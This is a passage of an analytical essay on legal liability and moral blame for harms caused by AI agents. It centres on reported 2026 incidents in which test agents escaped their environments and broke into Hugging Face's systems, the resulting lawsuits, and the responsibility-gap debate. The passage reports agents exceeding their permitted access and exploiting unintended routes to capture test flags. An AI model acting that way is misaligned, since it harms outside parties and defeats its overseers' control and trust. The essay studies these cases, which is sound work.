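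OpenAI, by contrast, won a Georgia defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he did not believe or publish the claim. The judge found that Walters had not shown carelessness or any loss. In both cases, nobody at the company saw the false statement before it reached a reader. The results differed largely because Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and paid for a ticket, while the journalist did not act on ChatGPT's claim.

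### Negligence and the suits over OpenAI's breach

In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of loss. A company can be liable even if nobody there saw the harmful event. The careless act may have happened weeks earlier, when an employee configured a test badly or decided not to monitor it, and an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work.

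In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand judged whether a defendant had taken reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). The defendant was careless if *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose that monitoring a test would cost $50,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $20 million break-in. The monitor would prevent an expected loss of $200,000, so under this rule the company is careless if it leaves the monitor off. If the monitor would remove only a tenth of that risk, its benefit is $20,000, which is less than its cost, and the company may reasonably do without it.

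Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care with AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under negligence law, when a company has taken every precaution worth its cost and an agent still breaks into somebody's computer, the victim bears the loss. The same is true of some road accidents, but drivers impose roughly similar risks on one another, whereas a laboratory testing hacking agents imposes a risk on people who impose none in return.

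US law has a stricter rule for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take care, such as blasting with explosives. Running models with their cybersecurity safeguards removed somewhat resembles blasting, but a court might refuse to apply the rule because judges have developed it mainly for physical harm. The rule would also be a poor fit for ordinary agents that millions of people use.

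The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* describes liability for autonomous agents as unsettled, because a developer might be liable for negligence only if a court accepts that such behaviour is a foreseeable risk. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. After the breaches of July 2026, a company would find it hard to claim that another was unforeseeable.

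Even so, neither of the two main Californian suits over the attack on Hugging Face is a negligence claim, partly because neither plaintiff was the victim. Hugging Face had not sued when the first suit began, and it might have had trouble with a negligence claim. In a 2019 case about a gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence when they had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face could meet the same objection if its main loss was the cost of cleaning up.

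#### The suit by a non-profit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to sue over a business practice that breaks another law, in this case the state's hacking statute. That statute applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it.

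A customer's use of the shopping agent complicated Amazon's claim against Perplexity under the same statute, but OpenAI's tests involved no customer. The bigger obstacle for LASST is the word "knowingly", because LASST has to link the staff's knowledge to an intrusion they discovered late.

LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that it "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, as long as that time was not spent preparing the lawsuit. LASST is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

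#### The suit by the State of California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November under the same Unfair Competition Law, and does not have to show that he was injured himself. He also claims public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

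Part of Bonta's case does not depend on who hacked Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. People at OpenAI wrote those statements, so a court could find the statements deceptive without attributing any agent's act to the company. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta still has to prove what OpenAI promised and that the promises were likely to deceive.

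The nuisance claim is more speculative. Californian courts have applied nuisance law to products before. In 2017, for example, an appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was harmful. OpenAI did not promote break-ins, and Bonta would have to persuade a judge that the continuing risk of another escape already interferes with a public right.

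OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In a negligence case, the argument that other laboratories have the same problem would be a weak defense. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs then carried radios, but he reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

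The penalties may be small, depending on how a judge counts violations. Xinhua reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. Counting each misled customer could make it far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it runs its tests, and those orders could cost it much more.

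### Defective products

A claimant in a product liability case does not always have to prove that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it tested the product thoroughly. The claimant has to prove the defect, a loss that the law covers, and a link between the two.

US judges disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims over the chatbot app Character.AI after her son's suicide, but only over the app's design, not the ideas in the conversations. OpenAI now faces similar claims. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit, filed on 1 June 2026, includes claims of negligence and strict liability. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) describes three further suits in San Francisco that allege negligence,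 product liability and wrongful death. These cases concern ChatGPT's effects on its users or people around them, not the July break-in.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

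The directive's rules on evidence matter most for unreviewed systems. A court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect when an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

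A maker can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence depends on what was discoverable, so a maker cannot rely on it merely because it never looked. A maker also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the sale if the maker still controlled the software through updates.

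The directive's liability rules apply to the company that sells the product, the maker of a defective component such as a model, anyone who substantially modifies the product, and the importer if the maker is outside the EU. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

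So a family could claim under the directive if an agent they had bought deleted their photographs. Hugging Face could not have claimed, even if the attack had happened in Europe after the start date, because only individuals can claim and OpenAI had not put the test models on the market.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped businesses bring claims based on fault. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, once a claimant had shown that a company breached a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. They could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by someone else's agent must therefore prove fault and causation under each country's ordinary rules, usually without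 access to the logs.

### Laws that rule out "the AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the defence Air Canada tried. According to Bot Mutiny, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024 that bars businesses from blaming generative AI as a defence to certain consumer-protection claims.

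AB 316 doesn't create a claim, so the plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim under other law. The defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. A developer may not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent did it, but it may argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to do it. A transcript of the agent's surprising behavior could support both arguments, so a judge may have to tell jurors which argument they may consider it for.

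In LASST's case, the statute stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the hacking law requires. The statute also refers to harm to the plaintiff, so OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST chose to spend its staff's time on the matter.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026. A victim would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted or ordered the action, a requirement that makes the hacking statutes hard to apply to agents. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it passed, Hugging Face would have a much simpler claim over a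 future break-in than any it has now.

The table compares these claims by what the claimant must prove, what tends to defeat them and who may have to pay.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What tends to defeat it | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright infringement (US) | A user infringed, and the provider induced it or tailored the service to infringement | Substantial lawful uses and no encouragement | The service's provider |
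| Vicarious copyright infringement (US) | A user infringed, and the company could supervise the user and profited directly | A flat fee that would be the same without infringement | The service's provider |
| Contract through an electronic agent (most US states) | Both sides agreed to deal electronically, and the program acted for the defendant | A mistake that the other side had reason to know about | The user or deployer |
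| Negligent misrepresentation (as in *Moffatt*) | Careless wrong information, reasonable reliance and a loss | Clear warnings, evidence of care, or no reliance | The deployer |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care that caused a foreseeable loss | Reasonable care, or a purely financial loss | Any party that was careless |
| Unfair competition (California) | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice, and an injury if the plaintiff is private | No proof of knowledge where the underlying law requires it, or no injury | The business |
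| Public nuisance (California) | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | No existing interference, or too weak a link to the defendant | Whoever created or helped create the nuisance |
| Defective product (EU) | A defect that harmed an individual | A business claimant, an unreleased system, or an undiscoverable defect | The maker, a substantial modifier or the importer |
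| SAFE AI Act (US draft, not law) | A model's unintended action against a third party | Congress has not passed it | The developer |

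## Deciding what anyone knew or should have known

A company can lose a negligence or product liability case even if nobody there knew about the harm. Most criminal laws, and some civil ones, apply only to people who knew or intended something, so "nobody looked" can be a defence. The strength of that defence depends on which state of mind the law requires and what people knew when they acted.

### Four grades of mental state

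US lawyers usually grade mental states with the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. Suppose a curator's crawler copies files from behind a hospital's login page without permission. The engineer who runs it could have any of four states of mind:

- **Intent.** She wanted the files and wrote the crawler to guess passwords.
- **Knowledge.** She wanted only public pages, but she noticed that the crawler was getting past the login and left it running.
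- **Recklessness.** She was aware of a substantial risk that it would get past a login, because it had done so before, and she ran it anyway without a good reason.
- **Negligence.** The risk never occurred to her, though a careful engineer would have thought of it and run a test.

The fact that nobody looked may be a defence against an accusation of knowledge, but it is not a defence against one of negligence. It may not be a defence against one of recklessness either, since the engineer could have recognised the risk without opening any files.

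In most ordinary criminal statutes, "knowingly" means being aware of the facts that made the act criminal, as Just Security explains. An engineer who sees the crawler get past the login acts knowingly, even if they believe this is legal.

When the defendant is a company, courts look at what its staff knew. A US company generally answers for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Deciding what the company knew is harder when several employees each know only part of the facts. In 1987 a federal appeals court, the First Circuit, let jurors combine what different employees of a bank knew, but in 2010 another, the D.C. Circuit, doubted that pieces of innocent knowledge could add up to a guilty mind. The warnings at OpenAI were also scattered among its staff, but by the company's account, even the staff's combined knowledge would not have told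 them that agents would enter Hugging Face's computers.

### Whether anyone intended the July break-ins

The offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that best fit the July break-ins require intentional access to a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in one part of the Act. The Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that Congress did so because senators did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access and worried about people who stumbled into somebody else's files.

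In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how weak network security was. He designed it to ask each machine whether it already had a copy. Even if the answer was yes, it would copy itself anyway one time in seven, in case administrators had faked the answer. Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would ask, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage. The judges held that he only had to intend the access, and upheld his conviction. He was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

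*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) supports a case against AI companies by citing Morris and a 2021 ruling about a Porsche software update that caused unintended damage. Both precedents show that not expecting the consequences is no excuse. But Morris built his worm to enter computers where he had no account, and Porsche meant to send its update, whereas OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack only practice targets and did not expect the access itself.

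Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, thought that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Under the department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Anthropic and OpenAI say that nobody at either company knew of the intrusions while they were happening.

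Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face breach, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. If an employee had broken in to get ahead in a work task, a court could treat that person's intention as the company's, but it could not do the same with an agent if it followed Judge Smith's view, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, that an agent is a tool.

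The main counter-argument is that the company's design choices establish its intent. *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, a blog post by the programmer mortoray (2026), lists these choices as the source material, the training, the environment and the configuration. On this view, a company that sets out to build a model good at breaking into computers intends the break-ins that follow. The post adds that intent carries over when a hacker aims at one system and ends up in another. That holds if the hacker also had no right to enter the first system. But OpenAI had the right to attack its own practice targets, so it had no unlawful intent to carry over.

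Foreseeability is easier to prove. *ExploitGym*, a paper with authors from OpenAI and elsewhere, described the hacking exercises in May 2026. According to a blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the model GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", the hidden tokens that prove a break-in worked, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through a weakness it was not supposed to use. Using an unintended route into a practice target is very different from attacking an outside company, but it does show that agents ignored the intended limits of a task. California's complaint, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), alleges that the company also missed warnings. Missing a warning is evidence of negligence, whereas understanding it and setting it aside is evidence of recklessness.

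Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, goes further. He thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know, and that by the second or third incident, a company that has a repeat is at least acting knowingly. But a company can know that a model could break out without knowing that it will. Anthropic's July search found intrusions in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone starting one such run would not know it would end in a break-in. If the company repeated all the runs unchanged, and each carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 99.8%. Courts do not usually treat this kind of statistical near-certainty as knowledge. For example, a construction firm may be almost sure that somebody will die on a huge project without knowingly killing the worker.

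Kajunju's argument is much stronger against a company that reruns a test without fixing what went wrong. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, about one run in five included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, and anyone who repeated those tests unchanged should expect the same.

Cohen and colleagues rely on a less demanding mental state, recklessness. One offence in the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless. It could be, but in that offence recklessness applies only to the damage, and a prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional. No offence in the Act covers access that is only reckless, which probably best describes what a careless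 laboratory does.

They also advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it. Such a record can show that the company had good reasons for taking the risk. It also proves that somebody recognised the risk, so a company that writes one and then ignores its conclusions is worse off than if it had written nothing.

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act. Bailey doubts that changing the law would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet that objection by making it a crime to recklessly release any software that enters other people's computers, whether a worm or an agent. But that would also expose careless hobbyists and security researchers to prosecution, which is roughly what senators wanted to avoid in 1986.

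### Illegal images that nobody opened

US federal law makes it a crime to *knowingly* possess child sexual abuse material, so having the file is not enough. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court interpreted the same word in the related offences of shipping and receiving such material. It held that a defendant must know what the pictures show, including that the person in them is a child.

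LAION is German and published links rather than pictures, so a US laboratory that downloaded the pictures in 2022 is a clearer example of possession. Some of the pictures were illegal, but if nobody at the laboratory knew that, it did not knowingly possess illegal pictures. Even if its staff had read the remark in LAION's chat channel that there was "no guarantee", that would not change this much, because the warning applies to almost any large scrape of the web. At most, it supports a charge of carelessness.

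The Stanford findings of December 2023 changed what laboratories could be expected to know. A laboratory that had tried to download a random hundredth of the linked images would almost certainly have tried to download at least one of the 1,008 confirmed abuse images. With a random thousandth, the chance was still nearly two in three. Staff who read the report and made this calculation would have good reason to think there was abuse material on their disks, even if they didn't know which files it was in. That may be enough for a prosecutor, because the federal offence includes knowingly possessing a disk that contains such an image. People who held fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them have a defence, but it would not help anyone with a large part of the dataset.

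Knowledge is much harder to dispute after a specific notice. If a child-protection organisation supplies the address or hash of a particular file, the recipient knows about that file, and a curator who keeps publishing the link is knowingly sending people to an abuse image. LAION withdrew its list at once, so its ignorance before the findings matters more than what it knew afterwards.

US law gives online services an incentive not to search their data for abuse material. A service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but it has no general duty to look for it. A company that scans its data therefore takes on work and publicity that it could have avoided by not scanning, at least until somebody else found the images.

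### The programmer's state of mind in *Quoine v B2C2*

The problem also arises in contract law. Singapore's law of *unilateral mistake* lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that the common-law rule requires actual knowledge. In the dispute over cryptocurrency trades that Quoine cancelled, both sides of the trades had used software, and no one at B2C2 had seen the trades before they happened.

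B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, wrote its trading program in June 2016. Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd* explains that he included extreme "deep prices" to protect the firm in uncertain markets. When a fault at Quoine left too few orders for the program to work from, the program fell back on those prices, and Quoine's system bought at them for its customers.

Four of the five appeal judges looked to what Boonen had known because a deterministic program, one that always does the same thing with the same inputs, does only what its programmer has set it to do, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* puts it. They asked whether he had actual or constructive knowledge (what he knew or ought to have known) that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The trial court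 had considered his state of mind only at the time he wrote the software, but the appeal judges extended the period to when the contract was made, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. Boonen had meant the prices as protection, so the trades stood.

This test works because somebody chose the price and could explain why. Kingsley Napley, a law firm, notes that the arguments might have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits. Suppose a firm trains a model to make money in a simulated market. The simulation includes some broken trading programs that accept absurd offers, and the model learns to make such offers whenever it detects one of these programs. The developer chose the goal and the simulation, but no line of code contains the strategy, and nobody at the firm believes anything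 about mistaken buyers. Under the Singapore test, the firm would probably keep profits that a human trader using the same strategy would have to give up.

The longer period that the appeal judges adopted helps a little. If staff review the first month's trades and see that half the profit came from absurd prices, the firm knows from then on. But a firm that never reviews its trades will not find this out. It is also unclear who counts as the programmer when one company trains a general model and another instructs it to trade. The company that trained the model does not know about the trades, and the one giving the instructions may know little about how the model chooses a price.

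Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. A court can answer that question even when no person held any belief about the trade, so it suits trained models better. But under this test a firm could lose trades it made in good faith, which is a serious problem in a market that depends on completed trades staying completed.

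### Wilful blindness

Courts have long recognised that people may avoid learning something so that they can plead ignorance. *Wilful blindness* means deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact one believes is probably true, and US courts accept it in place of knowledge. The leading definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*.

SEB had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. A Hong Kong company, Pentalpha, copied everything but the cosmetic features and supplied its version to Sunbeam for sale in the United States. SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent. Inducement requires knowing that the sales infringe, and Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent. But it had copied a fryer sold overseas, and its chief executive, John Sham, held many US patents and knew that such products usually carry no US patent markings.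 He then hired a lawyer to check whether Pentalpha could sell its fryer, without telling the lawyer that it was a copy. The justices could see no motive for this except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

The Court required that the defendant both subjectively believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The justices rejected that standard as too loose, because someone who knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is only reckless. They still ruled against Pentalpha, because the evidence met the stricter test.

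Justice Kennedy, dissenting alone, wrote that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. A person can think infringement quite likely and still honestly conclude that there is none. His objection has force in criminal cases, where people should be able to tell from the statute what it forbids. The majority's requirements partly answer it, because someone who honestly concluded that there was no infringement would have had little reason to keep the truth from their own lawyer.

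A court can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but not as intent. Wilful blindness could help a prosecutor prove that a laboratory's staff knew its agents had no permission to enter a computer, but not that anyone intended them to enter it.

### When a decision not to sample or log counts

People usually decide not to look to save time or money, and the two requirements from *Global-Tech* distinguish this from wilful blindness fairly well. The case concerned a patent, so the results below are inferences.

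| Decision | Did they believe the problem was highly probable? | Did they act to avoid learning of it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave logging off by default, with no complaints | No | No | Negligence at most |
| Switch logging off after staff report agents escaping a test | Yes | Yes, if that was the reason | Wilful blindness |
| Let an old deletion schedule run after a complaint | Perhaps | Doubtful, because they only failed to act | Recklessness, or wilful blindness if they chose it to avoid finding out |
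| Hire an auditor but hide that the data came from a pirate site | Yes | Yes | Wilful blindness, much as with Pentalpha |
| Take a sample, find illegal files and publish anyway | They know | Not needed | Knowledge |

The deletion schedule is the hardest case. The phrase "deliberate actions" suggests that doing nothing is not enough, but the Court cited with approval an appeals court decision that treated ignorance as deliberate when a defendant had facts pointing to crime and "intentionally failed to investigate those facts". A company that receives a credible complaint and chooses to let the relevant logs expire comes close to fitting that description.

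OpenAI's decision not to run its reasoning monitor on the July tests probably fails the first requirement. Staff knew of some escapes, but a prosecutor would need evidence that somebody thought a break-in at another company highly probable, and that they left the monitor off to avoid finding out. Without that evidence, the decision looks negligent, or reckless if staff recognised the danger.

How much a skipped check matters also depends on what it could have found. The confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B made up about one in five million entries, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had roughly a one-in-5,000 chance of including any. Skipping that sample would have concealed almost nothing. The decision not to match the images against known hashes mattered more, because that check could find them. Showing wilful blindness, however, would require proof that LAION skipped the check in order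 not to know, and the published accounts fit overconfidence in its filters at least as well.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep fewer records, since logs cost money and logs of private conversations can leak. A company that deletes chats after 30 days because it promised its users it would is not avoiding knowledge, even if the deletion also protects it in court. Motives can be mixed, and the best evidence of them is usually what people wrote when they made the decision. An email warning colleagues not to search the training data for pirated books, because "then we'd know", would be strong evidence of both requirements.

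## Deciding whether anyone deserves blame: the responsibility gap

A court can order a company to pay damages without finding that anyone there behaved badly. Blaming someone, however, means judging that they did wrong without an adequate excuse and can fairly face resentment, criticism or punishment. Some philosophers argue that a machine that learns can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame, a situation they call a *responsibility gap*. If they are right, an investigator could establish everything that happened in a pipeline and still find nobody who deserves blame.

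### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts with machines that do not learn. A manual describes what such a machine will do, so the operator can control it and is responsible for the results. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Occasionally, neither the user nor the maker is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, the technician can barely see, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

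Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, learning from its own camera which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. The argument has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
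2. The people who make and operate a learning machine lack that control and foresight for some of its particular acts.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. So there are harms for which nobody deserves blame.

Matthias spends most of his paper on how makers lose control of their machines. A neural network holds no list of what it has learned, so its maker can only infer this from tests. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and its maker must permit them. When one program evolves another, the designer does not write the final code. An agent may also act beyond its maker's "observation horizon", so the maker learns of a fault much later.

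Parts of this description fit today's pipelines well. In the *AutoData* experiment, an agent wrote the rules for choosing training documents, and OpenAI began shutting down its tests eight days after its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. Matthias's particular worry about machines that keep learning while in use fits less well. One example is a lift controller that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A developer normally fixes a language model's parameters before release, so it can test the model users will get, though not every request they might make.

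Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. His argument is more plausible about blame than about the law, because product liability and contract law can make a company pay for an act that nobody there controlled or foresaw.

### Weapons, punishment and four kinds of gap

Matthias largely assumes that a machine cannot deserve blame, while Sparrow (2007) argues for this claim in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and it would be a war crime if a human pilot had done this.

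Sparrow considers putting the programmers, the officer who launched the aircraft, or the aircraft itself on trial. The programmers are at fault if they were careless, but they may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a truly autonomous system can make choices that its programmers did not want or predict. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer is a better candidate if the weapon is merely unpredictable. Someone who fires long-range artillery, for example, accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the officer for its choice. As for the aircraft, he thinks we can hold something morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer in a way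 we would regret if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand enough to deserve punishment. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. Matthias had thought society could not realistically give up learning machines.

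Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), moves from war to everyday robots and separates compensation from punishment. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate victims. Punishment is harder, because on the theory he adopts an offender deserves it only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not for ordinary carelessness. Danaher also cites experiments in which people punished according to how blameworthy an offender was, even when they claimed to favour deterrence. He argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for somebody to punish, and often nobody will deserve it. He calls this mismatch the *retribution gap*.

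Danaher accepts that someone who believes in deserved punishment has nothing to worry about if no guilty person goes free, but he expects that the frustrated wish to punish will still do harm. People may turn on a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law. In an automated pipeline, the scapegoat could well be the person who clicked "approve", whom some writers call a moral crumple zone.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that this debate has been too narrow. They distinguish four gaps:

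| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for a wrong | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own conduct to one another | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that software produced |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare agency whose private contractor cannot or will not explain a mistake |
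| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager who sincerely believes that her product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

Matthias described only the culpability gap. An organisation can close the other gaps without finding anyone to blame, for instance by keeping records that let it explain why a page is in its training data. The manager in the last row resembles the LAION author who replied to a request about leaked medical records by saying that the curators did not host the images. If he sincerely thought that settled the matter, he lacked a sense of the curators' own duties, and understanding a neural network better would not have given him one.

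### Blame for the decision to use the machine

Many critics accept that nobody controlled the harmful act and look for an earlier act that somebody did control, an approach philosophers call *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but chose earlier to drink and then to drive.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's view that people remain responsible for what they delegate. On his view, clinicians who let software run a weighted lottery for scarce hospital resources are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board marked with the same weights. Lang and colleagues believe that gaps exist, but their conditions for blame help in tracing responsibility. Ignorance and lack of control excuse people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant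 or lacking control. A curator who does not know what is in a dataset because they chose to skip an easy check cannot use that ignorance as an excuse.

Schieman gives Sparrow a similar answer in *The Soldier's Share*. He argues that the moral principles we already apply to war are enough to settle who deserves blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongfully.

Defenders of the gap have several answers. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point" from responsibility for stranding the executive. Danaher argues that any blame the makers bear will be too weak to match a serious harm, because a large team shares it and none of its members controlled the robot. He also thinks it unfair to call people reckless just for building autonomous machines, since society does not say this about makers of other devices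 that people misuse.

These answers show that tracing cannot be automatic, but not that it fails. Matthias dismisses statistics, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against a mistake. But people can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will harm, as when someone throws bricks off a roof into a busy street. Likewise, anyone who repeated the UK AI Security Institute's tests unchanged could deserve blame without knowing whose systems the model would reach.

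Danaher's point about the amount of blame depends on a disagreement that has little to do with AI. Suppose two laboratories run the same careless test and agents escape from only one. Some people would blame both sets of staff equally, because they made the same choice. On that view, the amount of blame doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so it doesn't matter if the two fail to match. Others would blame the laboratory whose agents escaped more, just as the law punishes a drunk driver who kills someone more severely than one who gets home safely. They will sometimes feel, as Danaher does, that the available blame is too small.

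Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that no responsibility gap remains once responsibility has been traced. In their view, either the harm was blameless, as some accidents are, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for allowing an unacceptable risk. They see the real danger as a *control gap*, in which a machine is under less control than is needed to keep the risk morally acceptable. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

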